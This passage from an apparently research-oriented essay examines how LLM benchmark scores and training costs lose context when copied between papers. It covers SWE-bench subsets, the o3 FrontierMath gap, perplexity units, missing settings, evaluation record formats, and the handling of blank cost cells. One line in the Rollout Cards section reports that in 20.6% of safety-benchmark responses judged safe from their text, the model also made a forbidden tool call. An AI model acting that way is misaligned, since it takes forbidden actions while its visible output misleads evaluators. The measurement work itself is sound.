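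A larger confusion comes from reporting both percentage-point gains and relative gains as percentages. Luo and colleagues report a "+14.3% improvement" for DeepScaleR, which is a gain of 14.3 percentage points on AIME 2024, or about 50% in relative terms. Wang and colleagues report an increase in reasoning performance of more than 20%. That is a relative increase in their six-test average, which rose by 9.4 points. A later paper that copied both percentages would make Wang and colleagues' gain look larger, although it is smaller on both scales.

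### Tests that change under the same name

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-repair tasks taken from real projects. The model writes a patch, and the project's own tests decide whether it works. In 2025 developers of leading models reported scores on different parts of it:

- In February, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.7% on the 489 tasks that ran on its systems, which is 62.3% of all 500. A separate setup that generated several patches per task and picked the most promising one scored 70.3%.
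- In April, OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 54.6% on 477 tasks. It noted that the score falls to 52.1% if the 23 omitted tasks count as failures.
- In May, Anthropic used all 500 tasks for the Claude 4 models and removed a planning tool that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used. A note under its comparison table said that OpenAI's scores came from 477 tasks.

Counting the omitted tasks as failures is the cautious choice, since the model might have solved some of them. If GPT-4.1 had solved all 23, its score would have been 56.7%. The true figure is between 52.1% and 56.7%, a range wide enough to change the order of two models with similar scores. Readers can calculate this range from the notes, but papers that copy the score usually leave the notes out.

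Missing answers cause the same problem even when two groups use all 500 tasks. Masters and colleagues compared public submissions from two agent programs, SWE-agent and Agentless, both running the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 tasks and Agentless for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if a missing patch counts as a failure, and by 13.3 if tasks without a patch are left out. The two gaps imply that SWE-agent solved about 23% of all tasks but 26% of those it submitted a patch for, while Agentless solved about 39% either way. Either rule is reasonable, but a table that applied a different rule to each program would be wrong.

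OpenAI's o3 scored much lower on FrontierMath after its release than when it was announced. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal setup, allowed more computing per problem, or tested on a different set of problems, since the November 2024 version had 180 problems and Epoch AI's newer one had 290.

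The change in problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means the model solved 45. If the newer set includes the older one, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the others would still score 15.5%. The rest of the gap must come from the setup or the model. The ARC Prize Foundation said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested on its own puzzles in December. Two systems had the same name, so a copied score of 25% for o3 described a model the public could not use.

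A metric can change under its name too. Perplexity is based on a model's total prediction error on a text, divided by the length of the text:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\,\mathcal{L}/N}$$

Perplexity is calculated from the total error $\mathcal{L}$ and a count $N$ of either tokens or words. Batzner and colleagues calculated it both ways from the same total error. Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and OPT-6.7B scored 10.86 and 12.29. Lower is better, so Llama-2-7B leads by 5.4 per token and 3.5 per word. A table that gave word perplexity for one model and token perplexity for the other could show a gap of either 2.1 or 6.8.

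### Models that change names

A model's name may also change as a table passes from paper to paper. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists Qwen2.5-Math-14B as the starting model for DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model. Hochlehnert and colleagues list Qwen2.5-14B, which must be right, because Qwen never released a mathematics model of that size in the 2.5 series. Anyone who relied on the survey to retrain the model would look for weights that do not exist.

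Spelling differences can make one model appear as two in a dataset. In the database that Batzner and colleagues built from public results, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 entries and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604, and a ranking of the most-tested models lists them separately. Combined, they would have 1,214 entries and rank second, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211.

The opposite mistake, merging different models under one name, does more harm to a comparison. "GPT-4o" covers several dated versions with different weights. Batzner and colleagues therefore ask contributors to keep the date in a model's name if the developer includes one.

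### How common copying is

Türkoğlu also checked where the 40 reports on open-weight models got their comparison scores. Four took all of them from other reports, and 18 took some. Eight re-ran every rival under one setup. Most of the other ten do not state where their scores came from.

Only four of the 40 reports describe more than one training run or give a spread across runs, and none of those four is from 2024 or later. The reports mostly cover models trained from scratch, where a second run costs as much as the first. A group can retrain a small RL model for tens of dollars, so there is much less excuse for relying on a single run.

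Language models coded the reports, and nobody has yet checked their coding by hand. Two models read each report and a third settled their disagreements, while a script confirmed that every supporting quotation appeared in the text. The first two models agreed about copying in 82% of the reports and about repeated runs in 95%, so the main finding is unlikely to depend on a few misreadings.

Masters and colleagues examined the code in 50 popular repositories for testing and training language models. None reports the number of failed or skipped attempts next to its headline score. Of the 51 setups they assessed (one repository had two), 11 turn serious failures into ordinary low scores without any notice, 31 drop failures without a visible count, and nine log them elsewhere. A group that copies a score from such software cannot tell how many attempts are missing from it.

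### Missing settings and disagreeing scores

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audits about 100,000 results for 5,816 models, collected from leaderboards, harness logs and contributors. The results cover 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a metric, and 96.5% of these lack at least one setting needed to rerun them. The response limit is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

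Some of these settings were probably published but lost when the results were collected. For 180 pairs of a model and a test, the database has results from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' entries include 16.6% of the required settings on average, while the developers' entries include none. Yet developers sometimes publish their settings, as DeepSeek-AI did for its distilled models. The 96.5% therefore describes results as they appear in databases, which is the version many readers see.

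The figure also depends on the averaging method. Batzner and colleagues, whose database supplies data for the audit, report that 23% of entries give the temperature and 23% give the response limit. They weight 31 reporting formats equally, regardless of how many results each holds, so a few small, careful sources raise the average.

Scores from different organisations often disagree. Only 1.8% of the pairs have results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them.

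This threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, so on small tests it flags many differences that are due only to chance. The table shows how often two properly run tests of the same model, with identical settings, would differ by more than five points.

| Test | Runs by each organisation | Chance of a gap above 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SD of 4.8 points | 1 | 46% |
| AIME 2024, SD of 4.8 points | 10 | 2% |
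| GPQA Diamond, model at 80% | 1 | at most 21% |
| MATH-500, model at 85% | 1 | at most 3% |

If all 181 groups were single runs of AIME, 94 disagreements would be only slightly more than chance predicts, but if every test had thousands of questions, nearly all 94 would reflect real differences in setup. The groups cover many tests, so the share that reflects real differences lies somewhere in between. Dividing each gap by its standard error would identify real differences more reliably, but that requires the number of questions and runs, which the database often lacks.

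### Developers' scores and independent ones

Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the GPQA Diamond scores that developers of leading models report and the scores from its own tests. This is reassuring, at least for strong models on this test.

GPQA Diamond is a favourable case for comparing scores because it is multiple-choice, so graders rarely disagree about an answer. When Masters and colleagues re-graded saved GPQA responses under different extraction rules, the score moved by only one point. The test also has more than six times as many questions as AIME. Even so, if each side ran it once, a gap of up to about eight points could fail to reach statistical significance, so a developer could report a score a few points too high without the comparison revealing it.

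Other tests leave more room for choice. Masters and colleagues took saved outputs from several benchmarks and changed only the rule that turns them into a score:

| Benchmark | What the tester changed | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Test program | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Answer extraction | 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a language model as judge | 4.2 points |
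| τ-bench (customer-service tools) | Check the final database or the sequence of actions | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (data-science contests) | What counts as a pass | 20.9 points |

On τ-bench, changing the grader reverses the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap on MLE-Bench is less troubling. The same submissions score 34.2% if a pass means beating the median human entry, and 13.3% if it means winning a gold medal. The two scores measure different things, and they mislead only if a paper copies one without its definition of a pass.

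The agreement on GPQA is therefore compatible with the disagreement in the audit. Scores from well-resourced developers on a test with simple grading hold up well. Scores on small tests, or on tasks with many steps, need more context to be comparable. Outsiders also check these tests least. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 15.1% of the results on agent tests come only from the developer, compared with 0.8% on safety tests.

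### Three formats for keeping the context

Several groups have proposed standard records so that a score keeps its context when someone copies it.

Every Eval Ever is a database and a file format. Each file describes one evaluation of one model, and Batzner and colleagues provide converters for the logs of three widely used harnesses. In May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. A file must state who produced the result, which software and model they used, the scores and when the record was created. The temperature, the response limit and the individual responses are optional, because a stricter format would exclude most existing results. When two sources disagree, the database keeps both, and a correction adds a new file instead of changing the old one.

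Evaluation Cards combine this database with descriptions of the tests. Their software flags a result as hard to reproduce if the temperature or response limit is missing. For agents, it also flags results that lack the harness, the plan the agent followed or its limits. A second score measures the share of 28 descriptive fields, such as goals and known weaknesses, that are filled in for each test. The median is 10.7%. The cards also show whether a developer or an outsider reported each result.

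The minimum for reproducibility omits seeds and hardware, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. For an ordinary test, it also doesn't require the prompt, top-p or the number of runs. Open-RS3's first report would meet this minimum because its temperature and response limit are known, but those two settings don't help a reader reconcile the scores of 46.7 and 29.7. Requiring the number of responses per question would have been more useful, because readers would then have known whether to expect an error of one point or ten.

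Rollout Cards require the most information. A rollout is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, its tool calls, the results and any failures. A card contains every rollout behind a score, the rule used to compute the score, and a list of what that rule left out. Masters and colleagues applied new scoring rules to older public records. In one safety benchmark, 4,855 responses had passed as safe based on their text, but in 20.6% of these the model had also made a forbidden tool call.

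For a mathematics test, a rollout card would mean publishing every response along with the grading rule. A group that publishes a card can still choose a flattering metric, and privacy or licensing may force it to withhold some records. Masters and colleagues require the card to list whatever is missing.

| Format | What it requires | What a result can lack |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Source, software, model, scores, date of the record | Temperature, response limit, individual responses |
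| Evaluation Cards, rerun check | Temperature and response limit; for agents also harness, plan and limits | Seeds, hardware, number of runs, prompt |
| Rollout Cards | All attempts including failures, the scoring rule, a list of omissions | Records withheld for privacy or licensing, if the card names them |

### Comparing two sets of results question by question

Comparing individual responses is a sharper check than comparing two averages. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three older open models with about 7 billion parameters (Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon) on 14 tests from HELM. They converted both the official results and their own into the Every Eval Ever format. They matched questions using a fingerprint computed from the exact text of each prompt and its reference answer, then counted how often a question received the same score in both runs.

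Matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and test. The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item. Both sets had 1,000 questions with identical ID numbers and were drawn with the same seed, but they had no questions in common. A newer version of a common data library had put the listings in a different order before the software drew its sample. Comparing by ID number would have paired unrelated questions and produced a plausible but meaningless result.

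The largest disagreement among the other 39 came from Pythia on a reasoning test. The official answers were all empty and scored zero because the stop sequence was a line break, as in RedSage-Bench, and every official response began with one. The new run produced real answers, some of them correct. The difference probably came from the service that ran the model for the official results, since the new run used the same instructions on local software. The saved responses showed what had happened, but identifying the service required reading HELM's older code.

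On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two sides gave the same score about 92% of the time for all three models. This test samples at a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p_i$, two independent runs agree on it when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2 = 1 - 2\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

The term $p_i(1-p_i)$ also appears in the formula for the variance of a score, so the run-to-run variance on $n$ questions predicts the average agreement:

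$$\text{agreement} = 1 - 2n\,\text{Var}(\text{score})$$

For the distilled model on AIME 2024, with an SD of 4.8 points, the expected agreement between two runs is $1 - 2 \times 30 \times 0.048^2 \approx 0.86$, so they should disagree on about four of the 30 questions. If a re-test disagreed with a group's released responses on 12 questions, chance would be an unlikely explanation, even if the two totals matched. One pair of runs is a rough check, because the number of disagreements could easily range from one to seven.

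The WikiFact comparison was less controlled, because the official files contain one answer per question and the new ones contain five, although the instructions asked for five in both cases. Some smaller differences on other tests, mostly for Pythia, remain unexplained. Batzner and colleagues suspect the software that served the model, but they can't tell from their records whether the cause was that software or differences in numerical precision or the model files themselves.

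## Unavailable cost figures in comparison tables

Papers on cheap ways to train reasoning models usually compare costs as well as scores. Re-testing a model can fill in a missing score but not a missing training cost. If the developers published no cost, anyone compiling a comparison table has to estimate it or leave the cell empty, and either choice can change how the methods rank.

### Units of cost and how to convert them

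A cost column can list dollars, GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), arithmetic operations or the price per task of using the finished model. The first three usually measure training, which the developer pays for once. Users pay for every task, so a model that was cheap to train can still be expensive to use if its responses are long.

Dollars come from GPU-hours and a rental price:

$$\text{cost} = \text{number of GPUs} \times \text{hours} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

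Dang and Ngo compared the cost of their Open-RS models with that of several baselines, using hardware and hours from the original papers or GitHub discussions and prices from the cloud provider RunPod. The costs work out to $1.89 per GPU-hour for all four baselines trained on A100 GPUs. Their own run took 24 hours on four A40 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours at about $0.44 each, for a total of $42.

Both the GPU-hours and the hourly price can be uncertain. Dang and Ngo list DeepScaleR at 1,920 GPU-hours and $3,629, but Luo and colleagues, who built it, give 3,800 GPU-hours, about twice as many. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) uses the developers' own total of about $4,500, which implies a price of $1.18 per hour. At Dang and Ngo's price of $1.89 per hour, 3,800 hours would cost $7,182, so a table can list the same training run at anything from $3,629 to $7,182.

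Other conversions need further assumptions:

| Conversion | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| GPU-hours to dollars | A rental price, which depends on the provider, the date and the type of GPU |
| Hours on one type of GPU to hours on another | How much faster one type is for this kind of work |
| Operations to GPU-hours | The share of the GPU's top speed that the software reached |
| Tokens to dollars | Separate prices for input, output and cached tokens |

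The third assumption is the hardest to check. An A100 can do at most about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, one A100 would need 59 hours for the $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ operations that Limozin and colleagues estimated for LUFFY, but its developers reported 616 GPU-hours. If they used A100s, the GPUs averaged about a tenth of their top speed. This is plausible for RL, because generating responses one token at a time leaves much of a GPU idle.

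In *Tina*, Wang and colleagues converted in the other direction, estimating the operations for their models and the baselines from reported hours and hardware. They describe the result as independent of hardware, but it still depends on the speed they assumed, and any error in the reported hours carries over. Using 1,920 hours for DeepScaleR instead of 3,800 would about halve its estimated operations.

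GPU-hours also depend on the training software. Masters and colleagues list a case in which one framework took 3.1 times as long as another to complete one pass of GRPO training over GSM8K on matched hardware.

Testing a small model costs very little per task. *Tina* uses six tests with 1,070 questions in total, and running them cost about $1 per model, or about a tenth of a cent per response.

The price per task for a model behind an API depends on the number of tokens, which logging tools count differently. Providers often store the start of a long prompt for reuse in later requests and charge less for these cached tokens. OpenTelemetry, a widely used logging standard, includes cached tokens in the input count, whereas Anthropic lists them separately. Masters and colleagues found that this difference can double the count for a single request. A tester who multiplied the larger count by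 the full input price would overestimate the cost.

### What an empty cell can mean

The same dash or blank has several meanings in the papers discussed so far, sometimes within one paper.

| Empty cell | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Training cost of the re-tested baselines, Wang and colleagues | They trained nothing, so the cost is zero |
| Training settings of individual models, Wang and colleagues | The same as the default |
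| Cost of each starting model, Akgül and colleagues | Outside the comparison, which covers only later training |
| Temperature used for MiniMath, Hochlehnert and colleagues | Not stated by the source |
| Hours and cost of rStar-Math, Dang and Ngo | Not published |
| ReLIFT's reported score on Minerva, Limozin and colleagues | Not reported |
| ReLIFT's reported average, Limozin and colleagues | Withheld because one of the six scores is missing |

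The dash in the first row means zero, since the $6 total is the testing cost alone. In the fifth row, reading the dash as zero would make rStar-Math the cheapest model in the table, although it used by far the most hardware, with 80 H100 GPUs and 60 A100s. At the prices in these papers, $2.49 an hour for an H100 and $1.89 for an A100, running all of them would cost about $313 an hour and exceed Open-RS's $42 in about eight minutes.

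Some authors distinguish these cases. Dang and Ngo write 0 for training data that a method did not use and a dash for unknown hours. They note under their score table that a dash there marks an unavailable official score. Wang and colleagues explain the dash in their settings table but not the one in their cost table.

A missing cost can also appear as $0. The coding assistant Aider has several leaderboards that show what each model cost to test. Masters and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed at $0 on the editing leaderboard and at $14.41 on the refactoring and multi-language benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a paid model, so the $0 almost certainly means that nobody recorded the cost.

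SDMX, the standard that Eurostat and other statistical agencies use to exchange data, has separate codes for values that cannot exist, data that exist but nobody collected, and data that an agency has suppressed. It also has a code for estimates, while a true zero is an ordinary number.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses similarly defined marks to score each paper on five fields, including cost and the software around the model. A field gets 0 if the information is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is complete. Fields that don't apply are marked N/A and left out of the average.

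Even with definitions, choosing between 0 and N/A can be a matter of judgment. The original SWE-bench paper tests models with a plain prompt rather than an agent program. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave it 0 for the software field but accept that another auditor could reasonably choose N/A. An N/A would raise the paper's score by a quarter, because the same total would be divided by four instead of five.

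### How a blank changes a ranking

ReLIFT's missing Minerva score is an example of how a missing figure can cause problems in a comparison. The table uses the reported scores of three mixed-policy methods on six mathematics tests and handles the missing score in three ways.

| Method | Minerva | Average, blank read as zero | Average, blank dropped | Average over the five tests that all three report |
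|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-RFT | 40.3 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| LUFFY | 37.5 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 52.6 |
| ReLIFT | – | 43.6 | 52.3 | 52.3 |

Counting the missing Minerva score as zero puts ReLIFT last by a wide margin. Averaging only its other five scores puts ReLIFT first, because Minerva is a hard test that lowers the other two methods' averages. On the five tests that all three methods report, ReLIFT is last, but only 0.3 points behind LUFFY. Limozin and colleagues avoid the first two errors by leaving ReLIFT's average blank.

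Simple algebra shows what a reader can still conclude. ReLIFT's five scores add up to 261.5, so with a Minerva score of $x$ its average would be

$$\frac{261.5 + x}{6}$$

ReLIFT would pass LUFFY if $x$ were above 38.9 and Prefix-RFT if $x$ were above 49.3. The highest Minerva score among the published mixed-policy methods is 46.0, so ReLIFT is very unlikely to beat Prefix-RFT, but it could easily score above or below LUFFY.

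Missing costs also distort averages. Dang and Ngo's cost table has three 7-billion-parameter baselines. Two cost $1,088 and $1,633, and the third, rStar-Math, has a dash instead of a figure. The average is about $1,361 if rStar-Math is left out and $907 if its dash counts as zero. Both averages are probably too low, since rStar-Math's hardware suggests that it was the most expensive of the three.

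### Tina's 260-fold saving

In the abstract of *Tina*, Wang and colleagues report a cost of $9 for their best model, an estimated 260-fold reduction, but don't name the baseline. These figures imply a baseline of $2,340. The nearest published cost is the $2,268 that Dang and Ngo list for STILL-3, which would make the reduction 252-fold.

DeepScaleR is a better match for the ratio in the abstract, because its $3,629 is 259 times the $14 cost of Tina's full training run. The appendix supports this reading, because Wang and colleagues explain there that their cost comparison covers full training runs and leaves out testing. The $9 is the sum of $8 for training up to the best checkpoint and $1 for testing that checkpoint. The abstract therefore seems to combine a ratio based on $14 with a cost of $9, and Wang and colleagues kept both the ratio and the $9 in the ICLR 2026 version.

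The saving depends heavily on which costs a reader compares:

| Cost of Tina's best model | Implied baseline ($2,340) | STILL-3 ($2,268) | DeepScaleR ($3,629) | Open-RS ($42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9, training to the best checkpoint and testing it | 260 | 252 | 403 | 4.7 |
| $14, full training run | 167 | 162 | 259 | 3.0 |
| $31, full run and testing all 17 checkpoints | 75 | 73 | 117 | 1.4 |

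The last column is the closest match in method, since Wang and colleagues trained their best model on Open-RS's 7,000 problems. Dang and Ngo had already spent 86 times less than DeepScaleR by using fewer problems, fewer responses to each and cheaper GPUs. Tina's full run cost about a third as much as theirs, or 259 times less than DeepScaleR.

Tina's saving is larger on the other problem sets. Its counterpart to DeepScaleR, trained on the same problems, cost $84, or 43 times less than the original. Its counterpart to STILL-3 cost $59, or 38 times less. Part of the saving comes from generating only four responses per question, compared with DeepScaleR's 16. The 260-fold figure is a reasonable measure of how cheaply someone can reach a score similar to DeepScaleR's, but it doesn't measure how much Tina's training method saves on a given problem set.

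Wang and colleagues leave testing out of the comparison because several baselines did not report its cost. This treats all the models alike, but it favors the cheapest one. Testing Tina's 17 checkpoints cost $17, more than the training itself, and was necessary to identify the best checkpoint. Testing almost certainly made up a smaller share of DeepScaleR's cost, since even 100 checkpoints at $1 each would have added only 3%. Including $100 of testing for DeepScaleR and $17 for Tina reduces the saving from 259-fold to about 120-fold.

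### How often developers publish costs

Türkoğlu examined 40 reports on open-weight models. Only 12 give the compute, although 29 give the number of training tokens, and just one gives the compute, the token count and the data mixture. The sample probably overstates how common disclosure is, because it was limited to models whose documentation links to a paper.

Page 45 of the OLMoE report lists the compute used as 256 H100 GPUs for about ten days. That is about 61,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $153,000 at $2.49 per hour.

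Inference costs are even harder to find. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found none in the eight agent benchmark papers they audited. Without an inference cost, they point out, a reader can't tell whether a score comes from a single attempt or the best of a thousand. Running a full agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model, which gives testers a reason to run only some of the tasks without saying so.

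A single auditor read each paper once. For two of the eight papers, on OSWorld and MLE-bench, the full text failed to load, so the auditor used the abstract and the code repository instead. The auditor would have missed a cost reported only in the body of either paper, so "none of eight" may be a slight undercount.

Developers also sometimes publish a model's cost long after its release. DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 without a training cost. The version of the paper that *Nature* published that September puts the cost at about $294,000, based on 147,000 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each. This figure excludes the base model, DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run DeepSeek-AI had estimated at about $5.6 million. A table from early 2025 with a dash for DeepSeek-R1's training cost was correct at the time, but a new table that copies the dash would be out of date.

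### Estimating a cost or leaving it blank

Akgül and colleagues estimated unavailable costs when they compared their method, ReasonMaxxer, with 14 RL baselines. ReasonMaxxer replaces RL with a short round of training at the few points in a response where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain. They print the estimated costs in italics and explain in an appendix how they got them.

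The hardest case was Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers published no training times. Akgül and colleagues took the hardware from the public training scripts and the number of steps from graphs in the paper. They based the time per step on another project's figures, then multiplied it by 1.5 to 2 because Open-Reasoner-Zero's algorithm trains a second network alongside the model. They reported the midpoint of the resulting range, $103,000 for the 32-billion-parameter version. The true cost could be anywhere from about $88,000 to $118,000 because of the multiplier alone, and the other assumptions add more uncertainty.

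Because the paper includes its calculations, readers can find errors in them. The appendix gives 1,536 H100-hours for General-Reasoner, which would cost between $3,825 and $4,132 at the two H100 prices listed, but the table gives $4,600. The paper includes no calculation for the $100 it lists for a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO.

The ReasonMaxxer abstract describes a cost reduction of roughly three orders of magnitude. Dividing each baseline's cost by ReasonMaxxer's gives reductions from 10-fold to 4,120-fold, with a median of about 175-fold. Only four of the 14 reductions exceed 1,000-fold, and two of those, including the largest, are the Open-Reasoner-Zero estimates.

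Authors who estimate a rival's cost benefit from a high figure, and others may drop the label "estimated" when they copy it. For example, the origin of the $2,268 listed for STILL-3 is unclear. Dang and Ngo say the costs in their table are based on hours from papers or GitHub discussions. But Akgül and colleagues, who copied the figure, describe the hours behind it as Dang and Ngo's estimate, since STILL-3's developers gave no hardware details.

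Leaving unavailable costs blank mostly affects the least documented models, some of which are among the most expensive. Readers comparing the methods will then guess the missing costs, probably less carefully than the table's author would. Publishing an estimate with its calculation is better than leaving a blank, as long as the estimate's error is small compared with the difference the table is meant to show.

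Estimated costs can support a comparison when the gap between them is much larger than their likely error. If the estimate for the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model were three times too high, the true cost would be about $34,000, still more than 1,000 times ReasonMaxxer's $25, so ReasonMaxxer would still be far cheaper. The estimates for DeepScaleR and STILL-3 in Dang and Ngo's table differ by only a factor of 1.6, while the published hours for DeepScaleR alone differ by a factor of two, so those estimates are too imprecise to determine which of the two cost more.

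Savings need the most care when they are calculated against a run that never took place. Luo and colleagues describe DeepScaleR's 3,800 GPU-hours as an 18-fold reduction from the 70,000 or more it would take to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 70,000 is a projection, so the size of the reduction depends on how accurate that projection is.

### A workable convention

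Türkoğlu recommends that authors who can't disclose a figure name the omission, because silence leaves readers guessing. The same rule works for the cells of a comparison table, with a different mark for each situation:

| Situation | What to print |
|---|---|
| The cost is truly zero | 0 |
| No cost can exist for this row | n/a |
| Nobody has published the cost | n.r. (not reported), with the date of the last check |
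| The author or another paper estimated it | est., with the calculation and, if possible, a range |

The column heading should specify what the costs cover, such as a full training run without testing. The table should list GPU-hours and GPU type next to the dollar cost so that readers can apply a current price. An author who claims a saving should calculate it from costs that cover the same things, and use the low end of the range if the baseline's cost is an estimate. Averages and rankings should include only rows with a value, or only the tests that every row reports, and a note should list the missing rows.

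Applied to some of the models above, the convention gives the following table. It covers training after the starting model and excludes testing.

| Model | GPU-hours | Dollars | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B starting model | n/a | n/a | No further training |
| rStar-Math-7B | n.r. | n.r. | Hardware known, hours not published (checked by Dang and Ngo, March 2025) |
| DeepScaleR | 3,800 (A100) | 4,500 | Developers |
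| STILL-3 | est. 1,200 (A100) | est. 2,268 | Dang and Ngo, no range given |
| Open-RS | 96 (A40) | 42 | Developers |
| Tina, best model | about 14 (L40S) | 14 | Developers |

Tina's full run cost a third as much as Open-RS's but used only about a seventh of the GPU-hours, because Wang and colleagues paid more than twice as much per hour for a newer type of GPU.
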